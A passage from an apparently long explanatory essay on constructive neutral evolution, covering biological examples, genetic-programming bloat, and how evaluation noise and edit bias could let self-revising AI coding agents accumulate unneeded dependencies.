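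This standard is stricter than Stoltzfus's. Under it, the scrambled genes of ciliates would count as wandering, because nearly all possible arrangements are scrambled. Wandering can still leave a system with many parts it needs, but a process that removes parts more often than it adds them should shrink the system again. In a masking ratchet, many removals would fail, because taking out any one part exposes the damage it masked.

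The same rate of random mutation also lowered scores more in genomes with more genes. Walsh had to restart some trials because no offspring could match its parent's score, and these restarts may have excluded the most extreme cases. The model also followed one genome at a time in an environment that never changed, so it provides little evidence about competition between variants.

### Networks without a fitness score

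In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) let the environment change along with the agents. They live on a grid of reacting chemicals, where they can move, secrete a chemical or stay idle. The program doesn't use a designed score to choose which agents reproduce, but larger genomes use more energy, and it rejects offspring whose energy use would be too high. In the fifth version of the system, the agents' networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations, while their environments diversified.

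Sharma used sham controls in earlier versions to isolate the cause of such changes. A sham control runs the same machinery but blocks its effect. In the third version, agents in the sham condition used energy to secrete a chemical, but the program did not add the chemical to the environment. Complexity did not grow in either the real or the sham condition, each of which was run ten times for 50,000 generations. In the fourth version, which used a different kind of genome, complexity did diverge between the two conditions in a test with four random seeds, the numbers that set a simulation's random choices. These controls help explain what the earlier versions could do, but they don't identify the cause of the growth to 467 nodes.

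Sharma first described that growth as a "decoupling" of structure from function, which would make it a candidate for neutral accumulation, but concluded after four further tests that it was functional. The large network produced more varied actions than the small one and used energy more efficiently. When Sharma repeated the run with a limit of 52 nodes, progress stalled at generation 1,200 and the number of species fell to three, compared with 12 in the unlimited run. This is reasonable evidence that the agents needed to grow beyond 52 nodes, but it doesn't show that they needed 467.

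Another test points the other way. Sharma removed connections from the large network, and performance held steady until 80% were gone, then collapsed at 90%. Sharma takes this to mean that function is spread throughout the network. But if an agent performs as well with a fifth of its connections, many of the rest may be surplus, or they may help in situations the test didn't include. The pruning results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

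All four tests used one random seed. Watching the agents for 100 episodes gives a good estimate of how those agents behave, but they come from one evolutionary history, and another seed might not produce the same growth. The label "fitness-free" could also mislead, because the method for protecting new kinds of network from "fitter incumbents" depends on fitness sharing.

Walsh and Sharma each worked alone, so the same person wrote the simulated world, chose the measurements and interpreted the results. This makes it easy to mistake a programming error or an unusual choice of rules for a general finding. Both have published their code, so others can check it. Walsh's result is stronger because it comes from many repeated trials and also appeared in 64 trials with randomly placed opponents. Sharma's is better treated as a question for further experiments than as evidence for or against CNE.

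### Bees, beetles and laboratories

Some biologists think CNE also shapes animal behaviour. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) gives the egg-laying rituals of stingless bees as a possible example. Depending on the species, workers may bow to the queen, tremble, dart at her and retreat, or freeze before she lays her egg. Queens often lay successfully even among workers of another species, which suggests that many of these steps are unnecessary.

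Catherall-Ostler and Dixit propose that workers originally only touched the queen with their antennae when a cell was ready, which gave her a strong urge to lay. A worker that darted at her would normally risk a fight, but a queen with that urge would ignore it. A mutation that caused darting could then spread by drift, and other mutations could follow. This explains how useless steps might accumulate, but not why the bees would come to need them. If a colony lost the darting, the queen would presumably still lay, so purifying selection would not preserve it.

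Their example of burying beetles fits CNE better. These beetles raise their young on dead animals, and in some species the larvae can feed themselves. In *Nicrophorus orbicollis*, larvae generally die without their parents' oral fluids, even when given liquefied meat. Parents may once have left these fluids on the carcass by eating from it. Larvae with weaker jaws or missing digestive enzymes could then have survived, and the species could gradually have come to depend on parental feeding. A simpler arrangement works in related species, but nobody has reconstructed the order of events.

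The broader evidence for behaviour is indirect. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite work on animal signals, such as birdsong and lizard head bobs, that compared neutral models with models based on ecology or social life. The neutral model ranked first in seven of 13 comparisons. This supports a role for drift in how signals diverge, but drift can make a song longer without making any part of it necessary. A sceptic can also object that whole behaviours use more energy than a chance contact between two proteins, so fewer of them are likely to be neutral. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit reply that the changes could come in many small steps.

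They also extend the idea to culture, which is closer to research because people pass on methods by teaching and copying. Suppose a laboratory has one analyst who cleans the data and runs the statistics. It hires another, and the two divide the work. Each gradually forgets the other's half, until neither can complete an analysis alone. The laboratory now needs two people for a job that used to take one, even if the analyses are no better or faster. The division of labour made the forgetting harmless, much as a guide RNA does for a deletion.

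The comparison between culture and biology is complicated by the fact that people usually add a tool or a colleague because they expect a benefit, and they often get one. A spellchecker may help someone write faster, even if after years of use they spell worse without it. In that case the dependence is a side effect of a real improvement. People can also notice a dependency and remove it on purpose, for example by retraining both analysts, whereas a cell can lose one only through the right mutation. But people may decide that retraining isn't worth the effort.

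### The dispute over how much CNE explains

Catherall-Ostler and Dixit report that the biochemist Dave Speijer has criticized CNE as a complicated way of saying what biologists already knew, that neutral mutations can drift through populations. They reply that CNE, unlike drift alone, predicts when complexity should increase systematically. The reply is sound, but it means advocates must demonstrate a variation bias in each case, and many proposed examples consist mainly of a plausible order of events.

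Another objection is that the part that hides the damage may have evolved because it was useful. Chaperones, for instance, help other proteins fold, which can also make harmful mutations in those proteins neutral. CNE allows for this, as Muller's scheme did, but the more of a system's parts evolved through selection, the less of its complexity is left for CNE to explain.

Ruling out an advantage in the distant past is harder. A variant that reproduces just 0.1% faster per generation will become about 22,000 times as common relative to its rival after 10,000 generations, assuming both can keep growing. A comparison of yeast growth on a plate could easily miss a difference that small. Finnigan and colleagues acknowledge that specialization of the ring's proteins may have improved fitness. But they argue that a few common, damaging mutations are enough to explain the change, and that there is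 no evidence of a new function from genome-wide screens or from yeast lacking Vma11. The experiments therefore make an advantage unnecessary to explain the change, but they don't rule one out.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, shows that both processes can contribute to one structure. Its ancestors first formed pairs, then groups of four. According to Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, the pairing may have been neutral, but the groups of four immediately gained useful properties, such as cooperation between their parts.

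The conditions for CNE appear to be common. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite estimates that up to 20% of contacts between human proteins have no function, and that about 90% of amino-acid substitutions are harmless in some genetic backgrounds and harmful in others. Joseph Thornton, who worked on both the V-ATPase and the hormone receptors, expected to find a similar history in many molecular complexes, according to UChicago News' *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012). More cautiously, Chou and colleagues think the Fcy1 results remove the need to assume an advantage, but that biologists must still assess the role of adaptation in each complex separately.

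## Other ways complexity grows

CNE is one of several processes that can make a system more complicated. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* compares neutral and adaptive explanations, reports that biologists have no consensus, and suggests that different processes may operate at different scales. But the explanations lead to different predictions, which people can test experimentally in any system they can copy, edit and rerun.

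### Parts that grow apart

McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, argue that wherever there is variation and inheritance, complexity increases on average unless selection, another force or a constraint acts on it. They measure complexity only by differences among parts, so useless and even harmful differences count. Their example is a new picket fence with identical pickets. Pollen stains one picket, an animal chips the paint on another, and damp rots the foot of a third. The pickets become less and less alike, though nothing favours the differences.

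Brandon and McShea's *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory* illustrates the law with ten reptile teeth, each 20 mm long. At each step, every tooth becomes 1 mm longer or shorter with equal probability. The expected length stays at 20 mm, but the variance, the average squared distance from 20 mm, grows by 1 mm² with each step. A typical tooth is about 5.5 mm away from 20 mm after 30 steps, and about 11 mm away after 120.

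If selection removes teeth shorter than 15 mm and the jaw has no room for teeth longer than 25 mm, the lengths spread less than they would through random change alone. The shortfall measures how strongly selection and constraint keep the teeth similar. *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) gives equations that split an observed trend into the part expected from random change and a remainder. Brandon and McShea suspect that the remainder is usually negative for complexity, because they cannot explain the actual history of complexity without fairly consistent selection against it.

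Critics object that accidents are causes too, so a system with no causes acting on it would not change at all. This is mainly an objection to the name "zero-force", because the teeth still become less alike whether or not accidents count as causes.

The pickets in a fence can weather differently without coming to depend on one another, whereas constructive neutral evolution (CNE) makes parts interdependent. Swapping parts can distinguish the two cases. A fence still stands after two weathered pickets are swapped, but in the fungal proton pump, the protein Vma3 cannot replace Vma11.

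### Growth away from a minimum

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould offered another explanation that doesn't require complexity to be an advantage. Life has a minimum complexity, and the first cells were presumably close to it. Their descendants could become more complex but not much simpler, so random change made the most complex organisms more complex over time, while bacteria stayed simple and abundant. In a passive trend like this, the average rises because there is a minimum, even if gains and losses are equally likely everywhere above it.

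Walsh's trials without selection meet the conditions for a passive trend, because a genome starts with one gene and cannot lose its last one. With equal 1% chances of gaining and losing a gene, the average genome should have about eight genes after 4,096 generations. Growth slows because the average gain increases only with the square root of time. After four times as many generations, the average would be about 15 genes, whereas steady growth would have brought it to about 30.

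Researchers can distinguish a passive trend from CNE by looking at lineages far above the minimum complexity. In a passive trend, a system with 50 parts is as likely to lose one as to gain one, whereas under CNE, gains remain more common than losses until the system has used up most of its possible dependencies.

### Additions too slightly harmful to remove

The geneticist Michael Lynch emphasizes the limits of selection in small populations. Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, explain the condition, which goes back to Motoo Kimura's work on neutral evolution. A mutation behaves almost as if it were neutral when

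|*s*| < 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>

where *s* is the proportion by which the mutation changes the number of offspring, and *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed at random. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier.

The effective population size of humans is about 10,000, far below the number of people alive. Suppose an extra stretch of DNA reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 20,000. In a population of 10,000, such a mutation spreads to everyone about a third as often as a harmless one. In a population of a million, it almost never does. Species with small populations can therefore accumulate additions that selection would remove in a larger population. Palazzo and Kejiou report that less than 10% of the human genome is under selection.

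This account overlaps with CNE. Stoltzfus counts a change as neutral if its effect is much smaller than 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>, so a very slightly harmful addition can also be the first step towards a dependency. Palazzo and Kejiou describe a related process in which cells evolve quality-control systems that reduce the harm from many small defects at once, which allows more defects to accumulate.

Removing an addition helps to separate the two explanations. The system should do slightly better without an addition that was only a slight burden, and worse without one that other parts have come to depend on. Population size provides another test, because strictly neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in large and small populations, as the bakers' recipes did, while slightly harmful ones accumulate faster in small populations.

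### Complexity that pays for itself

Complexity can also increase because the new parts are useful. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* proposes a law that a system's functional information increases when many of its configurations undergo selection for a function. Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform the function at least as well as the system does. If one configuration in 1,024 performs that well, the system has 10 bits, and if only one in 2,048 does, it has 11.

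The law does not imply that the number of parts increases. For example, if a programmer replaces a long, slow routine with a short, fast one that very few possible programs could match, the program's functional information increases even though it has less code.

A part that is an improvement when it first appears can also become a disadvantage later. In *Embodied Computational Evolution*, simulated robots evolved under selection for better movement. During the first 30 generations, selection favoured both mechanical complexity in the robots' bodies and sensorimotor complexity. Later it still favoured sensorimotor complexity, but under some conditions it strongly disfavoured mechanical complexity.

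Deleting a part does not distinguish adaptation from CNE, because the system now needs the part in either case. A better test is to run the simpler ancestor on the same tasks, which a programmer can often do by restoring an old version of the code. If the ancestor does worse, the additions were beneficial.

### Bloat in evolved programs

The closest precedent in computing is genetic programming, which evolves programs through selection and random variation. Many of these programs are trees in which each node is an operation or an input. Subtree crossover replaces a branch of one parent program with a branch from another.

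In the early 1990s, genetic programming researchers noticed that average program size often stayed about the same for some generations and then grew rapidly, without a matching improvement in fitness, the score used for selection. *GP Theory and its Applications* reviews several explanations for this growth, called bloat, and concludes that none accounts for all the observations.

One explanation is that inactive code, which either never runs or produces a result that the program discards, protects a program's offspring. Suppose two programs have the same score and the same 20 active nodes, but one has 20 inactive nodes and the other has 180. If crossover cuts at a random node and ruins the program whenever that node is active, half of the shorter program's offspring keep its score, compared with 90% of the longer program's. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024)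 cites several studies that support the premise. Those studies found that genetic changes are more likely to harm offspring than to improve them and that many have no effect.

Another explanation is that crossover can remove small branches more safely than large ones. Removing inactive code leaves the score unchanged, and inactive code tends to lie near the tips of the tree, where branches are small. A larger branch is more likely to contain something the program needs. The replacement branch is of average size whichever branch is removed, so the offspring that still work tend to be longer than their parents. If they lost three nodes on average and gained ten, they would be seven nodes longer on average.

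The crossover bias theory attributes program growth to selection against the small offspring that crossover produces. Crossover alone doesn't change the average program size, because it removes as much code as it inserts. But it produces many very small programs, some with a single node, and these can hardly ever solve the problem. Selection discards them, which leaves programs of above-average size to reproduce. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, selection discards those too, and the average rises again.

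Bloat can also occur without crossover. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, studied programs that are lists of instructions and change through random additions and removals. They found that, for programs that differ from the best solution by a given number of instructions, additions were more likely than removals to produce better offspring. In their account, programs grow because selection keeps those improvements.

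### The size equation

An equation for average program size constrains all of these explanations. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) relates this equation to Price's theorem, a general result about how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and uses it to derive a length penalty that controls growth.

Suppose a population has *M* programs, and program *i* has size ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> and fitness *f*<sub>*i*</sub>. Let ℓ̄ be the mean size and *f̄* the mean fitness. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness, each draw picks program *i* with probability *f*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*M* × *f̄*). Symmetric crossover doesn't change the average size, so the expected mean size of the next generation is the expected size of a parent:

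(ℓ<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>*M*</sub>*f*<sub>*M*</sub>) / (*M* × *f̄*)

Subtracting the current mean size gives

expected change in mean size = (mean of ℓ × *f* − ℓ̄ × *f̄*) / *f̄* = Cov(ℓ, *f*) / *f̄*

The covariance, Cov(ℓ, *f*), is positive when larger programs tend to have higher fitness.

Four programs with 1, 19, 21 and 39 nodes have an average size of 20. The one-node program solves nothing and has a fitness of 0, while the others each have a fitness of 1. The mean of size times fitness is 79/4 = 19.75, and the mean size times the mean fitness is 20 × 0.75 = 15. The covariance is therefore 4.75, and the expected change in average size is 4.75/0.75, or about 6.3 nodes. Removing the one-node program is enough to raise the average to 26.3, as the crossover bias theory predicts, even though the 39-node program is no better than the 19-node one.

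With selection off, all four programs are equally likely to become parents, so the covariance is zero and the expected average stays at 20. This agrees with Walter Tackett's work. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* reports that he concluded in 1994 that growth is proportional to selection pressure and that bloat does not occur when fitness has no effect on which programs become parents.

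The equation holds only if crossover is symmetric, meaning that the choice of where to cut doesn't depend on which parent came first, and no other operation changes the average size. Its covariance form also requires selection in proportion to fitness. The result is an expectation, so the average size in a small population can still drift by chance.

Price's theorem has a second term for systems that break the condition on average size. This term is the average difference in size between offspring and their parents, which is zero under symmetric crossover. If each edit added 12 lines and removed 10 on average, the term would add two lines per generation even without selection. Conversely, *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018), which analyses a simple mutation-only algorithm, suggests that making deletions more likely than insertions would favour shorter programs.

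The two terms distinguish this kind of bloat from CNE. Selection directs growth in bloat under symmetric crossover, whereas in CNE variation bias directs it and purifying selection preserves the resulting dependencies. Bloated programs also don't necessarily need their extra code. The safe-removal explanation is closest to CNE, because it only requires selection to reject broken offspring. If an inactive branch later became active and hid damage elsewhere in the program, the program would start to depend on that branch, and bloat would have supplied the excess capacity for CNE.

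### A code base that doubles

Suppose an agent revises its own code for 100 rounds. The code grows from 10,000 lines to 20,000, while the agent's score on a fixed set of tasks stays at 60%. Any of these causes could explain the growth, and three experiments would help tell them apart.

In one experiment, researchers delete a random half of the additions. In another, they continue the loop with more precise tests, which reduces evaluation noise, the variation in score between repeated tests of the same system. In the third, they turn off selection by keeping every change, whatever its score.

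| Explanation | Delete half the additions | Test more precisely | Switch selection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNE | The score falls, although the original code also scored 60% | Growth through strictly neutral changes continues | Code keeps growing if edits favour additions, but the score falls because nothing preserves working dependencies |
| Zero-force law | The score barely changes | Parts diverge more slowly if the tests now detect harmful differences | Parts diverge at least as fast |
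| Passive trend | The score barely changes | Little changes | Well above the minimum size, the code is as likely to shrink as to grow |
| Lynch's account | The score rises slightly | Growth slows as the loop rejects more harmful additions | Harmful additions accumulate faster and the score falls |
| Adaptation | Performance falls, and the original code also does worse | Small benefits become visible and the loop keeps them more reliably | Useful additions no longer accumulate reliably, and performance declines |
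| Bloat | The score barely changes, but later edits may break the code more often | Growth continues or speeds up | Growth stops if edits do not favour additions |

Additions can be adaptive even when the score stays flat, because they could help with tasks outside the test or make the agent faster. Noise could also hide a benefit. With 100 independent tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a one-point improvement would be too small to detect. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about half a point.

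More precise tests would not necessarily reduce bloat. If noise in the test scores is unrelated to program size, it doesn't change the expected covariance between size and measured fitness, so selecting parents in proportion to fitness produces the same expected growth with or without the noise. If the loop instead picks parents by rank, more precise scores make selection more effective, so any advantage that larger programs have would make programs grow faster.

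In the deletion experiment, removing a function crashes any code that still calls it. Two useless functions can depend on each other, so deleting one can cause a crash even though deleting both may do no harm. Researchers should therefore delete related functions together as well as separately. They should also keep the agent from repairing the damage during the test, since a repair would show how easily the agent can remove a dependency, not whether the dependency exists.

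A single doubling is also weak evidence for a directional process. Researchers could rerun the 100 rounds many times from the same 10,000 lines. If that starting size is well above the smallest that works, a passive trend would make the code shrink about as often as it grows. The zero-force law can explain why copies of a function become different, but it doesn't predict extra lines, so something else has to create the copies.

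The 10,000 new lines may have several causes. Some may speed up the agent, others may never run, and a few may hide faults elsewhere in the code. Deleting each group separately would give a better estimate of how much CNE contributed than giving the whole code base one score.

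## How the biological conditions translate to an AI loop

Biologists developed CNE to explain cells, but its logic doesn't require genes. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) suggests that neutral change could also explain complexity in some non-biological systems, and treats this as an empirical question.

According to Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, CNE relies on excess capacity, epistasis, drift, variation bias and purifying selection. For an AI loop, these five translate to four conditions. The loop has to tolerate excess capacity. Its changes have to add more often than they remove. Additions have to become dependencies, which last only if the loop rejects versions that break. And the loop's tests must not distinguish the simpler version from the more complex one.

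Suppose a coding agent's prompt tells the model to close every bracket when it calls a tool, and the model always does. In one round, the agent adds a function that repairs malformed calls. The function has nothing to repair, so the agent still solves 60% of its tasks. A later edit shortens the prompt and drops the line about brackets. The model starts making mistakes, and the function repairs them. The score stays at 60%, but the agent now needs the function to maintain it.

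### Room for parts that do nothing yet

Excess capacity in an AI loop is any function, tool or instruction that the agent has but could do without. Software can contain a lot of it. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes an experiment that repeatedly mutated a small sorting program and kept only the variants that still passed its tests. The experiment ended with 100 working variants, each 250 mutations away from the original.

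For CNE, the spare part must also be able to hide damage, which *Robustness and complexity* (2023) calls buffering. In an agent, the buffer might be a retry after a failed call, a second parser, or a model that checks another model's answers. An unused currency converter is also a spare part, but it probably doesn't hide any damage.

This condition fails if the loop removes parts before anything comes to rely on them. *Cortex* (2026) describes a loop that screens new skills and rules for a coding agent and keeps those with a measured use or gain. In its trials, the loop kept none of the 20 placebos and neither of the two harmful skills. But the agent never opened any of them, so the trials didn't show how the loop would treat a useless skill that the agent does open. Penalizing length could also remove spare parts, since a longer prompt costs more to run even if it solves the same tasks.

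### More additions than removals

The counterpart of mutation bias is the mix of edits that the agent proposes. The relevant measure is how many dependencies form and dissolve, although people more often measure length. *SkillZip* (2026) reports that the written skills of self-revising agents grew to 3.1 to 6.7 times their initial size in five rounds. In *SkillZip Pro* (2026), more than half of the text added in each round repeated earlier text, because updates could only append. The bias in such a loop is partly a design choice that a different update rule could change.

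Stoltzfus's systemic bias is harder to apply to an AI loop. It comes from the number of possible states in each direction, as does the random wandering that Walsh tested for. A language model doesn't choose at random from all possible programs, so counting those programs doesn't predict what it will write.

The loop may have kept longer versions because they performed better, so growth in a normal run doesn't show that the proposals themselves are biased toward growth. Researchers can separate proposal bias from the effect of selection by turning selection off, as *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does to study a language model's edits. The condition fails if unselected edits remove dependencies at least as often as they add them when the run starts well above the smallest working size.

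### From addition to dependency

Researchers can check whether the bracket-repair function has become a dependency by testing four versions of the agent:

| | Original prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the repair function | 60% | 45% |
| With the repair function | 60% | 60% |

Shortening the prompt or removing the function alone does not change the agent's score, but doing both lowers it by 15 points. If the agent scored 60% with either prompt, with or without the function, there would be no dependency.

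The loop never produced a version with the shortened prompt and no repair function, but a programmer can build one in minutes. The loop's history also shows the order of events, which biologists often have to infer. If the prompt edit had come first, lowered the score to 45% and led the agent to write the function, the function would be an ordinary repair and not a case of CNE. Total length can be misleading, because the edit that created the dependency shortened the prompt.

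The tests must also cover a dependency for purifying selection to preserve it in an AI loop. If no test task includes a failed tool call, the loop could delete the function without changing the score. The agent would then fail when it encountered such a call in real work.

### What selection cannot detect

The drift barrier comes from how chance and selection combine in a finite population. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a mutation eventually spreads to every member of a population, which biologists call fixation. For organisms with two copies of each gene, it is

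chance of fixation = (1 − e<sup>−4*N*<sub>e</sub>*sp*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−4*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup>)

where *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, *p* is the share of gene copies that carry the mutation at the start, and e is about 2.718. Here *s*, the selection coefficient, is the effect of a single copy, positive for a helpful mutation and negative for a harmful one.

Kimura modelled how selection and chance change the mutation's share of the population, *x*. Selection changes *x* by an average of *s* × *x*(1 − *x*) per generation, while chance adds a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>). Dividing twice the average change by the variance cancels the *x*(1 − *x*) and leaves 4*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*, the quantity in the exponents. The balance between selection and chance is therefore the same whether the mutation is rare or common.

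In an idealized population of 1,000 in which everyone breeds at random, a new mutation starts on one of 2,000 gene copies, so *p* = 0.0005. As *s* approaches zero, the formula approaches *p*, so a neutral mutation has one chance in 2,000 of taking over. A mutation with a 1% advantage has a chance of about 2%, which is 40 times as high, but it still usually disappears. One with a 1% disadvantage almost never takes over.

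With an advantage of only 0.01%, the chance is 0.061%, and with an equally small disadvantage it is 0.041%. Both are close to the neutral 0.05%, so luck matters far more than whether the mutation helps or harms. Such a mutation is effectively neutral. The condition is that *s*, ignoring its sign, is well below about

1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>)

which is 0.05% here. Palazzo and Kejiou's limit of 1/*N*<sub>e</sub> is twice as large, but both are rules of thumb for a gradual change.

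### Evaluation noise in place of drift

An AI loop that keeps one current version has no population for an edit to spread through. Chance still affects which version it keeps, because a worse version can score better on the test by luck. Similarly, genetically identical yeast cells make different amounts of the same protein, so some grow faster for reasons their offspring don't inherit. Wang and Zhang (2011), in *Impact of gene expression noise on organismal fitness*, found that this weakens selection in much the same way as a smaller population would.

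For pass-or-fail tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, as

SE = √(*q* × (1 − *q*) / *n*)

where *q* is the success rate and *n* is the number of independent tasks. With 60 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The loop compares two scores, and the variances of two independent tests add up, so the standard error of the difference is 6.5 × √2, or about 9.1 points.

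Suppose an edit lowers the true score by one point. That is only 0.11 standard errors of the difference, so on a normal curve the edited version still comes out ahead about 46% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.71 points, and the edited version comes out ahead about 8% of the time.

The normal curve doesn't account for ties, which are fairly common in a short test. With 60 tasks, the two versions tie about 7% of the time. A loop that requires a strictly higher score would therefore keep the harmful edit about 42% of the time, and one that also accepts ties would keep it about 49%.

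Using more tasks doesn't help the loop reject an edit that has no effect. Apart from ties, such an edit scores higher than the version without it half the time, whether the loop uses 60 tasks or 10,000. Similarly, population size doesn't affect the rate at which strictly neutral mutations become fixed.

The two processes can even follow nearly the same curve. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* describes simulations that start each mutation at a share of one half, to save computing time, so that a neutral one has a 50% chance of fixation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, Kimura's formula then simplifies to

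1 / (1 + e<sup>−*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup>)

This is an S-shaped curve very similar to the one for a noisy test. If one point of score corresponds to a 1% reproductive advantage, the curves nearly match when *N*<sub>e</sub> is about 1.7 divided by the standard error of the difference, written as a fraction. That gives an *N*<sub>e</sub> of about 19 for 60 tasks (1.7/0.091) and about 240 for 10,000 tasks. Because the noise falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, the loop would need roughly 17 million tasks to match the human effective population size of about 10,000.

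The two processes match in how well they separate good changes from bad, not in how fast changes accumulate. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) reviews models in which a population moves from one state to the next, one successful mutation at a time. This is an approximation in biology, where several mutations may be spreading at once, but it exactly describes a loop with a single current version. The rate of change in such a loop is the number of edits proposed per round multiplied by the chance that the loop keeps each one.

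Whether an agent grows depends on both the noise in the tests and variation bias, here a tendency to propose more additions than removals. Suppose that over 20 rounds an agent proposes 16 additions that would each lower its score by one point and four removals that would each raise it by one. If the loop tests both versions on 60 new tasks each round, it keeps about seven additions and two removals, so the agent ends up larger and scores about five points lower. With 10,000 tasks per round, it keeps about one addition and nearly all four removals, so the agent shrinks. The agent's size stays about the same at roughly 3,500 tasks per round, where a removal is four times as likely to pass as an addition, which cancels the four-to-one bias in the proposals.

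### Old records and bundled edits

The rule for comparing scores also matters. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that runs one experiment at a time and reverts each change unless the result improves on the current champion. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch also keeps a code change only if the metric improves, according to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026).

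If such a loop never retests its champion, a lucky score becomes hard to beat. Suppose an agent proposes 100 edits, none of which has any effect. The first has a one-in-two chance of beating the original's score. The second replaces the champion only if it gets the highest of three scores, the third only if it gets the highest of four, and so on. The expected number of edits kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

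compared with about 50 if the loop retests both versions every round. An old record therefore blocks most neutral edits, but it also blocks small improvements. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a different safeguard, a second run for any gain small enough to be noise.

Useless additions can also pass a perfectly precise test if they arrive with something useful. This is the counterpart of what Stoltzfus and other biologists call hitchhiking. For example, a patch might contain five lines that fix a fault and 40 that do nothing. The loop tests the patch as a whole and keeps all 45 lines. Changing one thing at a time, as the architecture-research loop does, limits this but slows progress.

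### Testing both versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are harder than others, so a version can look worse just because it received a harder set. Giving both versions the same tasks removes much of this effect. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × *r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>)

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on individual tasks. With 60 tasks and *r* = 0.5, the standard error falls from 9.1 points to 6.5. The edit that costs one point then comes out ahead 44% of the time instead of 46%. With 10,000 tasks, the figure falls from 8% to about 2%. Using the same tasks thus makes a good test better but does little for a small one.

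A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the noise in the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the noise in one model's score. That is what the formula gives for *r* = 0.5. Two versions of one agent may be more alike than two separate models, but even identical agents can get different results on the same task because a language model's answers vary between runs.

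Wang calls the variation between runs of the same task prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of tasks data noise. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before a standard significance test detects the difference. Comparing the models on the same problems, or averaging over several runs, lowers this to about 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

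A test with little noise can still miss harmful edits. If an agent always solves the same 30 of 60 tasks and always fails the rest, it gets the same score every time. An edit that harms only kinds of task not in the test would leave that score unchanged, so the loop could not detect the harm by repeating the test.

Most tests are small because large ones take too many runs. The number of runs is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of tasks, so testing 100 candidates on 10,000 tasks takes a million runs (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new coding agent on 10 tasks, the more promising ones on about 60, and only the strongest on 200. The paper also estimates the noise in the system's scores.

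Reported error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. A reported error bar of 6.5 points could then be between 11 and 16. One cause is that related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, as if the test had a ninth as many independent questions.

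The condition that the versions can't be distinguished by testing fails if the loop can reliably measure how much its additions reduce performance, or if it prefers the simpler version when scores are close. For additions that don't reduce performance on any task, only the preference for simplicity would make the condition fail.

### Where the analogy is weak

A language model can foresee some consequences of a change because it can read the code before editing it. It might notice that the repair function is hiding a fault in the prompt and restore the missing line. However, foresight can also create excess capacity. Programmers often add checks for errors that haven't happened yet, and if a model does the same, later edits can cause damage in more ways without lowering the score.

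AI loops can also delete deliberately. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent with a library of written skills that drops any skill it hasn't selected for five rounds in a row and merges new skills that closely resemble old ones. This should remove a lot of clutter, but a skill that only compensates for damage elsewhere stays in use, so it isn't dropped. The agent can also promote a skill to a standing rule, which then appears in every prompt and is exempt from deletion.

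*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes the popularity of memories, skills, tools and editable harnesses to the fact that people can inspect and reverse changes to them. An edit is harder to reverse once other changes build on it. In the bracket example, undoing the repair function alone lowers the score by 15 points, while undoing both edits does not lower it. Somebody has to know that the two edits must be undone together, or go back to a much earlier version and lose the improvements made since.

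AI loops also differ from biology in how lineages copy from each other. Anthropic runs teams of AI agents that do research in separate sandboxes but share findings and code. If one agent finds a simpler design, the others can adopt it without retracing their own steps. Bacteria also exchange genes, but they can't evaluate a gene before taking it up. Sharing can also spread the repair function to agents that never needed it, and they may then come to depend on it.

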